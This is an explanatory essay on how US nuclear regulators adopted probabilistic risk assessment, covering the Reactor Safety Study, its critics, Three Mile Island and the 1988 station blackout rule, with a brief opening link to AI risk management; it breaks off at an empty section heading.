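# Risk modelling in nuclear power and aviation: how regulators adopted it and what it contributed to safety

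## What risk modelling is and what would show that it made things safer

Risk modelling is the practice of setting out the ways a technology could cause harm and estimating how likely and how severe each would be. Nuclear and aviation regulators began with fixed engineering requirements and added calculated accident probabilities over the second half of the twentieth century. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that the two industries made "dramatic safety gains" by institutionalising risk management with rigorous modelling at its core, and urged AI developers to do the same. They wrote that modelling is "part of the explanation" for the improved safety.

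The statement that risk modelling contributed to safety is vague, because it would be true whether modelling had prevented one accident in forty years or most of them. It also combines the claim that regulators and companies built modelling into their work with the claim that accidents became rarer because they did. Rules and records can settle the first claim, but the second is harder to establish because reactors, airliners and the people who run them changed in many other ways over the same decades.

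### Deterministic analysis

Deterministic analysis means showing that a design survives a fixed list of assumed failures, without calculating how likely they are. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, based most of its early rules on this approach. The NRC says its staff asked what could go wrong and what the consequences would be, and answered using experience, test results and expert judgement.

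The entries on the list are design-basis accidents, which the rules require a nuclear plant to be able to withstand. One example, from the NRC's 2013 glossary of risk terms, is a complete rupture of the largest pipe carrying reactor coolant, with water escaping from both broken ends. The analyst assumes that the pipe has broken, then calculates how the emergency cooling responds and how hot the fuel becomes. The plant passes or fails depending on whether the result is within a limit, such as 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 °C) for the metal tubes that hold the fuel.

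Several conventions make this a severe test. Analysts build in margins by choosing pessimistic assumptions wherever data are thin. Under the single-failure criterion, they must also assume that one safety component fails in addition to the accident. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* (2005) explains that emergency cooling has to work despite that failure and the loss of the outside electricity grid. Designers meet the criterion by installing duplicate components. *Application of the Single Failure Criterion to the Advanced CANDU Reactor (ACR)* (Nie, Stretch and colleagues, 2006) describes its purpose as protection against random failures, a qualification that becomes important below. The last convention is defence in depth, which means providing several independent layers of protection so that the failure of one does not cause disaster. At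 a reactor, the physical layers are the fuel tubes, the sealed cooling circuit and the containment building around them.

Aviation has tests of the same kind. Touzet and colleagues cite the rule that an airliner must still be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, no matter how rarely engines fail then.

Likelihood still plays some part in this way of working. Somebody decided that the largest pipe break belonged on the list and that the most extreme earthquakes did not, and the NRC acknowledged in 2005 that such choices contain "implied elements of probability". The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) defends the original conservatism, arguing that nobody yet had much experience with nuclear power. But the NRC came to regard the largest pipe breaks as very rare, and worried that preparing for them so thoroughly could weaken protection against more likely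 accidents.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which most other countries call probabilistic safety assessment, puts numbers on the likelihood. The standard statement of what it does comes from two American risk analysts, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, they wrote, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

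R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

They objected to the common formula "probability times consequence". It gives the same result for an accident that kills one person every year and one that kills a thousand people once in a thousand years, though few people would regulate the two alike. The formula is still used, including in the NRC's 2005 text, partly because a single number is easy to compare with a numerical safety goal.

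To build the list, analysts start from an initiating event, such as a broken pipe or a lost grid connection. They then draw an event tree, a diagram that branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. The NRC's glossary illustrates this with a parachutist. The jump is the initiating event. If the main parachute opens, the jumper floats down; if it fails, the reserve may open; if both fail, the jumper dies. To estimate the probability at each branch, the analysts draw a fault tree, which traces a safeguard's failure back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. The reserve parachute's tree includes a tangled canopy, a broken rip cord and a dead battery in the automatic release. Analysts stop subdividing when they reach parts for which they have failure data.

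A full nuclear model contains thousands of accident sequences, and analysts can take it to three levels. A Level 1 PRA follows accidents as far as damage to the reactor core. Level 2 adds whether the containment holds and how much radioactive material escapes, and Level 3 adds deaths, illness and economic loss outside the plant. Most US work stops at Level 1, which mainly produces the core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year in which the fuel overheats and is damaged. Core damage does not necessarily mean that the fuel melts or that radioactive material escapes the building. NRC's *Core damage frequency* ties the figure to "the way a reactor is designed and operated", so it describes a particular plant and changes when the plant's design or operation changes.

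The estimate is very uncertain. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, an NRC report (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), gives the example of a plant for which analysts are 90% confident that the core damage frequency lies between one in a million and one in ten thousand per reactor-year. The median is one in 100,000, but the mean, which NRC staff compare with their guidelines, is 2.7 in 100,000 because a small chance of much higher frequencies pulls it up.

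A more basic objection is that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick described a critic who worries only about the accidents that analysts have not thought of, and they conceded the point. They replied that every alternative to a reactor has the same defect, and that analysts can add a category called "other" and estimate its probability from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. The first reply is fair, but the second is less reassuring than it seems, partly because engineers cannot strengthen a plant against accidents that nobody has identified. The estimate itself is also weak. If a fleet has run for 1,000 reactor-years without an accident of some unlisted kind, the record is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of three such accidents per 1,000 reactor-years.

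Aviation uses different forms of risk modelling. Certification engineers work to probability targets that vary with the severity of the failure. Airlines and regulators often place hazards on a grid of likelihood against severity, using rated categories instead of calculating frequencies. Touzet and colleagues count both as risk modelling, provided someone has worked out how the hazard could lead to harm.

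### Two diesel generators

An example with invented numbers shows what the probabilistic method adds. Suppose a nuclear plant loses its grid connection 0.04 times a year, or once in 25 years on average. It has two backup diesel generators. Either can run the emergency equipment alone, and each has a 0.03 probability of failing when needed.

A deterministic reviewer assumes that the grid is down and that one of a plant's two generators has failed, and passes the plant if the other generator can supply enough power. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan*, the manual for the agency's licence reviewers, sets out essentially this test. It calls for enough on-site power to handle design-basis events after the loss of the grid and a single failure. The same plant would pass this test even if its generators failed ten times as often, though separate quality rules should catch generators that unreliable.

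A probabilistic analyst multiplies. Total blackout requires the loss of the grid and of both generators:

0.04 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.000036 per year

That is 3.6 blackouts in 100,000 years. But the multiplication is valid only if the generators fail independently, and twin machines in the same plant have a lot in common. A common-cause failure is one cause that disables several supposedly independent components at once. The NRC's glossary gives bad fuel oil, a plugged radiator and faulty bearings as examples. A mechanic who makes the same mistake on both generators could also disable them.

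Suppose that 5% of each generator's failures come from causes that disable both. The probability of 0.03 then splits into 0.0015 for shared causes and 0.0285 for separate ones. Both generators are out if a shared cause strikes or if each fails by itself:

0.0015 + (0.0285 × 0.0285) ≈ 0.0023

Multiplied by 0.04, this gives about 9 blackouts in 100,000 years, two and a half times the first answer. Shared causes make up one in twenty of each machine's failures and about two thirds of the blackouts. Adding generators makes the gap wider, if the shared causes disable all of them:

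| Generators installed | Blackouts per 100,000 years, all failures independent | Blackouts per 100,000 years, 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 6.1 |

If the generators fail independently, adding a third generator cuts the risk about 33-fold. If they also share causes of failure, it removes only a third of the risk, and adding more generators cannot bring the figure below 6, because the shared causes alone produce that many. The owner would do almost as well, at 6.4, by keeping two generators and halving the shared fraction, perhaps by buying a different make or never letting one crew service both in the same week. A deterministic reviewer who counts duplicates cannot compare these two options.

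Regulators now take common-cause failure into account. The definition of an alternate power source in US federal regulations requires "minimum potential for common mode failure" with the plant's other supplies. According to NRC guidance, the agency's analysts who assess faults found by inspectors report that a raised potential for common-cause failure is often a substantial part of a fault's seriousness.

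The weakest part of this calculation is the 5% shared fraction. If the fraction were 1%, the two-generator plant would black out 4.7 times in 100,000 years, and at 10% it would do so 15 times. Failure records do not always help to choose between such values, because they usually show how a machine failed but sometimes omit why. The better remedy also depends on the fraction. At 1%, adding a third generator is much more effective, leaving 1.3 blackouts per 100,000 years, compared with 4.2 if the shared fraction is halved. At 10%, halving the fraction is more effective, leaving 9.2 blackouts, compared with 12 with a third generator.

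A blackout is also only one branch of the event tree. If crews fail to restore power before the fuel overheats in one blackout out of ten, this sequence adds about 9 in a million per reactor-year to the plant's core damage frequency. The analysts repeat the calculation for pipe breaks, fires, floods and other initiating events, and add up the results.

### What "institutionalised" means

For the purposes of this claim, risk modelling is institutionalised when a rule requires the model, decisions depend on it, and staff use data to keep it current. A company that commissions a model and then doesn't use it has not met this standard.

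US nuclear regulation fits some parts of this description better than others. According to Siu and colleagues, anyone seeking certification of a new reactor design must submit a description of its PRA and the results, and operators of newly licensed plants must maintain and upgrade the model. However, the NRC's general policy statement of 1995 encouraged PRA without requiring it. Decisions depend only partly on the models, because under risk-informed regulation the NRC considers probability estimates alongside fixed requirements and does not replace those requirements with them. Upkeep is the best-developed element. The agency maintains its own Level 1 models of every operating US power reactor, and analysts routinely revise failure rates as operating records accumulate.

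Keeping the models up to date also allows a partial check against operating experience. Siu and colleagues report that component failure rates in older PRAs broadly agreed with later statistics. Reliability estimates for whole systems were reasonably consistent with experience for four of the five system types compared, and there was too little data on the fifth. For some initiating events, early analysts had relied on expert judgement and overestimated the frequency. These comparisons support the estimates that go into a PRA, but core damage is too rare to confirm the overall estimate of its frequency. They also don't show whether calculating the risk made anyone safer.

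### Three grades of evidence

A fall in accidents after regulators adopted risk modelling is the weakest evidence that modelling improved safety, because other things were changing at the same time and could have caused the fall. For example, US regulators settled their requirement for abundant emergency core cooling in 1971, four years before the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, the first comprehensive PRA of nuclear plants. Any safety gain from that equipment would appear in the record after 1975, but the study would not have caused it.

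The reactor record is also too short to show much. If 100 reactors each have a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 per year, the chance that they all run for 30 years without a core damage accident is 74%. Halving the frequency would be a large improvement, but it would raise that chance only to 86%. Thirty years without an accident is therefore weak evidence that a fleet has the lower frequency. A single accident is similarly weak evidence against the models. Siu and colleagues point out that a PRA does not predict which accident will come next, so an accident that the analysts rated as unlikely does not by itself prove them wrong. That is correct, but by the same reasoning a run of years without accidents is little evidence that they were right. Airliners fly often enough for accident rates to show real trends, which helps to measure the improvement in safety but does much less to explain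 it.

Better evidence exists where a model exposed a weakness that was then fixed, because the change to a pump, procedure or rule can be traced back to the calculation. This holds only if the model came first. Analysts developed detailed fire models after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, so the models did not reveal that danger. The analysis did come first for shutdown risk. A French study around 1990 found that core damage during low-power and shutdown operation could, under some conditions, be about as frequent as at full power, and the NRC responded by commissioning studies of two American plants. Those studies were further analysis, however, and did not themselves fix anything. Changing a rule does not always improve safety either. PRA results have also led the NRC to relax requirements. For example, it relaxed those for controlling combustible gas in some types of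 containment after studies indicated that the existing rules would not help in the accidents that mattered most. Such a change may save money without reducing safety.

Even when a repair fixes a real weakness, the size of the safety gain is uncertain. If the only measure of improvement is the drop in core damage frequency calculated with the same model, an error in the model will distort the estimated benefit too. Inspectors or a minor incident might also have revealed the weakness a year later without the model.

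The strongest evidence is a comparison that shows what would have happened without the modelling. No regulator assigned PRAs to plants at random, so the available comparisons are between plants, airlines or countries that adopted modelling at different times or to different degrees. These comparisons can easily mislead. Siu and colleagues reject accident rates pooled from the world's reactors because the risk at each plant depends heavily on its own design and operation, and the same objection applies to comparing early adopters with late ones.

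A real emergency sometimes makes it easy to infer what would have happened without risk modelling. For example, a plant might buy an extra generator because of a PRA, later lose the grid and both of its original generators, and keep the fuel cool with the extra one. Showing that the PRA helped requires evidence of why the owner bought the generator as well as of what it did in the emergency.

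## The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island, 1957 to 1979

### Early attempts to calculate the risk

American regulators initially worked without accident probabilities, largely because their attempts to calculate them failed. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over its regulatory work. An early worry for the AEC was Hanford, in Washington state, where General Electric (GE) ran reactors that made plutonium for weapons. In 1950 the AEC's expert safety committee feared that one of these reactors could run out of control and explode more violently than anyone had assumed. The NRC's historian, Wellock (2021), reports in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that proof of a one-in-a-million chance of disaster would have settled the committee's concerns.

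Without such a number, the committee relied on distance. Its rule set the radius of the empty zone around a reactor, in miles, at one hundredth of the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. A 250-megawatt reactor therefore needed 0.01 × √250,000 = 5 miles. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, an NRC history (Bartel, 2016), shows that some of these zones extended beyond even the huge Hanford site. In 1953 GE's head of statistics at Hanford proposed instead to break a disaster into a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, study each one and combine the results. PRA still works this way, but GE concluded after eight months that it could not produce realistic figures. Its staff struggled to imagine every route to failure, their failure records did not suit the calculation, and neither the statisticians nor the engineers knew both statistics and reactors.

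In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published WASH-740, a report on the worst accident that a commercial reactor might suffer. Congress had asked for it while preparing a law on compensation for nuclear accidents. Analysts at Brookhaven National Laboratory assumed that a reactor lost its cooling water and that the emergency cooling and the containment both failed. They estimated that this could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. To estimate the likelihood, the AEC polled experts and settled on about one in a million per reactor-year, while admitting that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Some of the experts had refused to give a number because doing so would suggest that such a number could exist. Critics of nuclear power could now cite an official death toll, and the AEC had no credible probability to show how unlikely the accident was.

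An update begun in 1964 made the problem worse, because newer reactors were larger and held more radioactive material. The worst case rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths. The AEC again looked for probabilities to put this in context. A contractor, working from very limited operating records, could say only that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 reactor-years. If the true rate were that high, 1,000 reactors would have two major accidents a year. Another estimate, which combined failure data with judgement, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion per reactor-year. The highest and lowest figures differed by a factor of 20 trillion. AEC staff considered the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

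Stephen Hanauer, an AEC technical adviser, gave good reasons for staying with deterministic analysis. Analysts could not yet show that they had considered every type of failure, that their models matched real failures, or that they had enough data.

### The dispute over failed shutdowns

By 1969 the AEC needed to know how likely a reactor's shutdown system was to fail during a transient. Transients are disturbances, such as the loss of the pumps that feed water to the steam system, that require a reactor to shut down quickly. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, raised the question and estimated that shutdown systems failed about once in every 1,000 times they were needed. Transients happened about once a year at each plant, so a country with 1,000 reactors could expect about one failed shutdown a year.

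GE put the probability at less than one in 400 trillion. Hanauer called this "nonsense" and told superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Epler's estimate allowed for common-cause failures. One had already occurred at a reactor in West Germany, where a manufacturing defect disabled the shutdown relays. Treating duplicate parts as independent can easily produce figures as small as GE's. On that assumption, five parts that each fail once in 1,000 demands would all fail together once in a quadrillion.

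The argument led AEC staff to write down an informal numerical goal for the first time. The goal was that a major accident should have a probability of no more than one in a million per reactor-year, and any single accident scenario no more than one in ten million. Nobody could check the second figure against experience, since 100 reactors would have to run for 100,000 years to produce one such event on average.

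### Why the AEC commissioned a full study

Until 1966 the AEC could argue that the containment building would hold in any accident. That year, experts reviewing plans for large reactors at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York realised that a molten core might melt through the reactor vessel and breach the containment. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later explained that the AEC could then no longer say the damage described in WASH-740 was impossible, and had to argue that it was very improbable.

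The AEC changed its rules accordingly, but without doing any calculations. A 1965 draft of its design criteria had required the containment to survive if the emergency cooling failed completely. The 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin" against such a failure, and it applied the single-failure criterion to more systems, including emergency cooling and electrical power. Protection now depended more on pumps and valves working when needed, and the AEC had no accepted estimate of how reliable they were.

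Bell Labs developed fault trees in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme. Nuclear engineers adopted them, at first mainly to compare designs, because estimates for a whole plant could be badly wrong. In Britain, the nuclear safety expert F. R. Farmer objected that the choice of design-basis accidents was arbitrary, and in 1967 he proposed judging a whole range of accidents by probability and consequence. His curve set the highest acceptable probability for each size of release of iodine-131, a radioactive substance that reactor accidents can spread. If only the average release mattered, a release ten times as large could be allowed a tenth as often. Farmer believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, so his curve required large releases to be rarer than that.

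Political pressure did more than the new tools to get a study started. In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel asked for the unpublished update of WASH-740. The AEC refused, but promised a new study. A new environmental law required the AEC to assess the effects of the plants it licensed. The AEC left the worst accidents out of these assessments, arguing that their probability was about one in 100 million. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted evidence for that figure. In 1971 a federal appeals court ordered the AEC to consider a wider range of hazards, and the following year opponents accused it of stifling a staff witness at hearings on emergency cooling. By 1973 a lawyer for antinuclear groups was threatening to sue for the update, and the AEC decided to release it.

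Wellock shows that senior AEC officials hoped the new study would "bury" WASH-740 and reassure the public. James Ramey, an influential commissioner, resisted any calculation of consequences and said of the study, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." Saul Levine, the AEC official who managed it day to day, wanted a method for settling technical disputes such as the one over failed shutdowns.

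### How the study worked

The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it. The work took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million.

Rasmussen's team modelled two plants. Surry 1, in Virginia, has a pressurised-water reactor, which keeps the water around the fuel under enough pressure to stop it boiling and makes steam in a separate circuit. Peach Bottom 2, in Pennsylvania, has a boiling-water reactor, in which the water boils around the fuel and the steam drives the turbine directly. The team chose them because they were the largest plants of each type about to start up, and applied the results to the 100 plants it expected to be running by about 1980.

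Rasmussen's team had planned to rely on fault trees, but these could not easily describe how a plant's safety systems affect one another during an accident. The team therefore used event trees to lay out the accident sequences and fault trees to estimate the probability of failure at each branch. This produced thousands of sequences, and the analysts picked out the few that accounted for most of the risk. Wellock considers combining event trees with fault trees the study's key innovation.

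The fault trees needed failure rates for pumps, valves, pipes and other parts. Reactors had not run long enough to supply all of them, so the analysts added records from other industries and used expert judgement where records were lacking. They argued that an estimate of very small risks could be wrong by a factor of ten and still be useful. They also reported that their estimates were close to the measured failure rates for whole systems, where those existed.

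The model included two main kinds of human error. Maintenance workers could leave equipment disabled before an accident, and operators could make mistakes during one. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) later pointed out that the data for both were weak and that the model underestimated operators' ability to improvise a response.

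Rasmussen's team regarded common-cause failures as the most uncertain part of the work. The team included some of them in the failure probabilities. Elsewhere it calculated a low and a high figure for the combined failure and chose a value between them.

Finally, the analysts estimated how much radioactive material each type of accident would release and what it would do to people nearby. They modelled 140,000 combinations of release size, weather and exposed population, using weather records and census data from actual and planned reactor sites.

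### What it found

The Reactor Safety Study estimated the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, or an average of one every 200 years for 100 reactors. This was 50 times higher than the one-in-a-million figure that people in the industry had repeated since the 1950s. Rasmussen himself had given the commissioners a rough estimate of one in a million in May 1973, before doing much of the fault-tree work. The agency that paid for the study wanted reassurance, so the higher result is some evidence that the analysts did not simply work towards the answer it wanted.

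The Reactor Safety Study estimated much less harm than WASH-740. The most likely core melt would cause less than one early death. The worst accident it calculated would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards, but had a probability of about one in a billion per reactor-year.

The ranking of accidents mattered more for safety than either total. Small leaks, transients and human error contributed more to the risk than a sudden break in the largest pipe, the accident on which the rules centred. Bartel explains that after a large break the pressure in the reactor drops quickly, and automatic low-pressure pumps can pour in large volumes of water, whereas a small leak leaves the pressure high, so operators have to use high-pressure pumps that deliver much less water. GE had already argued in the 1960s that the official list of accidents overlooked small mishaps. The study supported this concern with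 numbers from a much more detailed model.

At least one finding led to a repair. The study found that the largest contributor to core melts in the pressurised-water reactor was a problem with check valves, which let water flow in only one direction. Lewis and colleagues wrote in 1978 that the reactors with this problem had already received attention. This is the kind of traceable evidence needed (see the previous section), though any estimate of the benefit still depends on the study's own probabilities.

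### The criticism

Most readers saw only the executive summary, which compared reactor accidents with plane crashes, fires, dam failures and meteorites. It estimated that someone living near a reactor had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. The charts made the reactor figures look as reliable as those for plane crashes and fires, although the reactor figures came from a new and uncertain calculation and the others came largely from records of real events.

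The charts of deaths also left out much of the harm because they counted only deaths soon after an accident. For an accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor-year, other figures in the summary imply fewer than ten early deaths but about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, which would total several thousand cases. The summary gave the cancer figure several pages after the charts, beside a normal rate of 17,000 cases a year in the exposed population.

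A June 1976 review, *Reactor safety study (wash-1400)*, found significant parts of the study deficient or dependent on unjustified assumptions. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) also challenged the study. Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for the subject, complained to the NRC that the report gave a misleading impression of certainty. In July 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including past critics and defenders of the study.

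Lewis and colleagues supported the method and criticised the way Rasmussen's team had applied it. They could not tell whether one in 20,000 was too high or too low. They were sure, however, that the stated uncertainty, a factor of five in either direction, was too small. One of their examples was the probability that three neighbouring control rods in a boiling-water reactor would all fail to enter the core. The study took the chance that one rod fails as about one in 10,000. If rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a trillion. For an upper limit, the team assumed that one failure in 100 disables all three rods, which gives one in a million. It then took the geometric mean of the two:

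√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion

The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower limit was absurdly low, yet using it reduced the estimate by a factor of 1,000. An ordinary average of the two limits would have been about 500 times the study's figure.

They preferred a later estimate by NRC staff for the failure of the whole shutdown system. Light-water reactors in the United States and abroad had run for 659 reactor-years, and a test at one reactor in Germany had found the system out of action. With monthly tests, a fault of this kind would last about two weeks on average before anyone found it. The chance that the system is out of action when needed is then:

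(1 ÷ 659) × (2 ÷ 52) ≈ 0.00006, or about one in 17,000

This was four to five times the study's figure. The study's error for the whole system was therefore much smaller than the control-rod calculation suggests, although an estimate from a single failure is uncertain.

The study's treatment of the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry had a different fault. Four valves that relieved pressure in the reactor stopped working five and a half hours into the fire because the tank that supplied them with compressed air had run out. Rasmussen's team treated the failure time as random and calculated a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues noted that, by the same reasoning, a car that had just gone 250 miles on a full tank would have a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next. They were also unconvinced by the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added very little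 to the risk.

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, an industry-side reply, disputed part of this, arguing that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high. But it also estimated that the stated range of uncertainty was 13 times too narrow, so the two sides agreed that the study understated its uncertainty.

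The NRC accepted the review on 18 January 1979. In a statement to Congress, its chairman said the agency withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the study's overall risk estimate as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). In 1975 the NRC had called the study "soundly based and impressive". The statement still supported wider use of PRA in regulation. Staff could use the method to compare accident sequences or designs, but could not make the study's probabilities the main basis for a decision. Newspapers concentrated on the withdrawal, and many people inside the agency seem to have done the same. Tom Murley, later a senior NRC official, recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff" (quoted in Wellock, *The Reactor Safety Study*, NRC blog, 2011).

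### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered a partial core melt. The accident began with a transient, when the pumps that supplied the steam circuit stopped. The reactor shut down as intended, but its fuel continued to produce heat. Backup pumps should have kept water flowing to carry that heat away, but a maintenance error prevented this. Pressure rose in the reactor's own cooling circuit until a relief valve opened, as it should have. The valve then stuck open and let reactor coolant escape, which turned the transient into a small leak.

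The operators did not realise this, because the control panel indicated that the valve had closed. They misread the state of the reactor and turned off pumps they needed. As the pressure fell, the remaining coolant began to boil, and after about an hour the pumps that circulated it started to shake because they were taking in steam. The operators shut these down as well. The fuel overheated and part of it melted. Some radioactive gas escaped from the plant, but according to Bartel the public did not receive a significant dose.

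The accident, in which a small leak and operator error destroyed a reactor, made the study look much better. Opponents had accused its sponsors of trying to sell nuclear power, and the NRC had just withdrawn its support for the study's headline risk estimate. The official inquiries into the accident included a presidential commission under John Kemeny and an NRC inquiry under Mitchell Rogovin. Wellock writes that the post-accident commissions called for greater use of risk assessment. The NRC and its contractors began research on human error, fires and earthquakes, and later studies applied PRA to many more plants. By 1982 the NRC's chairman was describing PRA as important for licensing, rules, new designs, and research and inspection priorities.

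### Whether the study predicted the accident

Wellock calls the study prophetic about the weaknesses behind Three Mile Island. This is fair if it refers to the general type of accident. Rasmussen's team had identified transients, small leaks and human error as major contributors to risk, and all three were involved in the accident.

The study did not predict the sequence of events at Three Mile Island. Bartel notes that its model of Surry had no path in which operators misread an instrument and turned off pumps they needed. This is a serious omission, because the operators' actions turned a manageable leak into a core melt. The team also had not modelled Three Mile Island, whose reactor came from a different manufacturer and had steam generators unlike Surry's, so the accident sequences at the two plants are not directly comparable.

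Bartel also credits the study with predicting that the plant would contain the effects of severe core damage, but this is only partly right. Rasmussen's team did expect most core melts to do little harm to the public, and the accident at Three Mile Island did little. But the team assumed that molten fuel would eventually melt through the concrete floor and that the soil would trap most of the radioactive material. At Three Mile Island the fuel never left the reactor vessel.

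One accident is limited evidence about the estimated frequency. At the study's central estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in the 659 reactor-years that NRC staff had counted was about 3%. At the top of the study's range, where the frequency was five times higher, the chance was about 15%. The accident therefore gives some reason to think the central estimate was too low for the plants of the time, but does not rule it out.

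In September 1978 Lewis and colleagues told the NRC that its research and regulatory priorities did not adequately reflect the Reactor Safety Study's finding on transients, small leaks and human error. In January 1979 the commissioners ordered staff to write detailed procedures for using risk assessment by 30 June, but the accident at Three Mile Island happened three months before that deadline. Better training for small leaks might have helped the operators there, though no one could have learned from the study which instrument would mislead them.

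## Plant-by-plant risk studies and the station blackout rule

Risk studies of American nuclear plants in the 1980s repeatedly identified station blackout as one of the larger dangers. In a blackout, the plant loses both the electricity grid and its own emergency generators, so it has no alternating current (AC) to run most of its large pumps. In 1988 the NRC issued a rule to reduce the risk. The rule's history begins with a finding in the Reactor Safety Study and includes new generators that kept a Florida plant powered after a hurricane.

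### How a blackout damages the fuel

Much of the equipment that removes heat from the fuel after a shutdown needs AC power. Pressurised-water reactors have a backup pump that can supply water to the steam generators without it, and batteries run the instruments and controls, which gives the crew some time to restore power. As the blackout continues, however, the batteries run down, the backup pump's water tank empties, and coolant may leak through the seals of the main circulation pumps. The systems that cool the containment and clean its air also have no power, so a core melt during a blackout threatens the public more than many other core melts, as Rubin explained in the NRC's case for the rule, *Regulatory/Backfit Analysis for the Resolution of Unresolved Safety Issue A-44, Station Blackout* (1988).

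Most losses of grid power are short. Crews restored power within about half an hour in half of the cases and within three hours in 90%, and severe weather caused most of the long outages. Enabling a plant to withstand a blackout for a few more hours can therefore reduce the risk considerably.

### From "incredible" to a leading risk

The NRC's design rules required reliable grid connections and emergency generators, but did not require a plant to survive the loss of both. Regulators had considered this combination "incredible", according to a later NRC account. The Reactor Safety Study challenged that view in 1975, when it found that blackouts could contribute substantially to the risk at one of the two plants it examined.

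Operating experience also caused concern. Emergency diesel generators had failed in numerous tests, several plants had lost all power from the grid, and a few had briefly lost all AC power. In 1980 the NRC designated station blackout an unresolved safety issue, based on both these operating records and the modelling, which showed how much such failures could matter.

Before the NRC had a general rule on station blackout, a licensing appeal board estimated the frequency of blackouts at the St. Lucie site in Florida as between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per year. It considered this high enough to make blackout a design-basis event for the new Unit 2. The NRC's commissioners upheld the decision but did not extend it to other plants.

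The agency's researchers then collected records of grid failures and generator tests, built fault trees for 18 types of emergency power system, and drew event trees for four typical plants. *Evaluation of Station Blackout Accidents at Nuclear Power Plants* (Baranowsky, 1988) combined the results. A typical plant lost grid power about once in ten years, and the estimated frequency of a blackout was about once in 10,000 years. Blackouts were typically estimated to cause core damage two to four times in 100,000 reactor-years. Earlier PRAs had put the typical total from all causes at six to eight, so blackouts accounted for between a quarter and two thirds of it. The estimates for individual plants differed by a factor of more than 100.

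### What the 1988 rule required

The rule, *Loss of all alternating current power* (eCFR), is still in force. It requires every light-water reactor to keep its core cooled and its containment intact through a blackout of a specified length, and then to recover. The length depends on how many spare emergency power sources the plant has, how reliable they are, how often the plant is likely to lose grid power, and how long restoring it would probably take.

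An owner can meet the requirement by showing that existing equipment would last long enough, by improving it, or by providing another source of AC power. If tests show that this source can supply the plant within ten minutes, the owner need not analyse how the plant would cope without power. Where reactors do not share emergency generators, the extra source needs only enough capacity for a blackout at one reactor. This assumes that only one reactor at a site would lose AC power at a time, but several did at Fukushima in 2011.

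NRC guidance turned the four factors into a table of required times, ranging from 2 to 16 hours. For example, a plant with two generators, one of which is enough, and an average grid connection has to last four hours if each generator fails no more than 2.5% of the time. If the failure rate is between 2.5% and 5%, the plant has to last eight hours. Above 5%, the owner is expected to improve the generators. Rubin calculated what the required times would achieve at three kinds of plant, all with average grid connections:

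| Emergency generators | Failure rate of each | Required survival time | Core damage per 100,000 reactor-years if the plant can last 2 hours | Core damage per 100,000 reactor-years if it meets the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, of which 1 is needed | 2.5% | 4 hours | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 2, of which 1 is needed | 2.5% | 4 hours | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| 3, of which 2 are needed | 5% | 8 hours | 9.0 | 0.6 |

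All three plants would satisfy the single-failure criterion, yet their calculated risks before the rule differed by a factor of nine.

NRC staff decided against requiring every plant to withstand a blackout for the same length of time, because a four-hour requirement would leave some plants with a substantial risk and an eight-hour requirement would force others to spend money for little benefit. They also decided against requiring another generator or an independent cooling system at the riskiest plants, which would have cost $10 million to $30 million each.

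The staff expected the rule to cut the industry-average frequency of core damage caused by blackouts from 4.2 to 1.6 per 100,000 reactor-years. For 125 reactors with 25 years left to run, this would reduce the chance of at least one such accident from about one in eight to one in 20.

The industry instead proposed voluntary measures, including blackout procedures and better monitoring of emergency power, but these did not require plants to withstand a blackout for any set length of time. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Dark and Dangerous* blames the industry's "strenuous objections" for a delay of more than a decade.

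### A risk study for every plant

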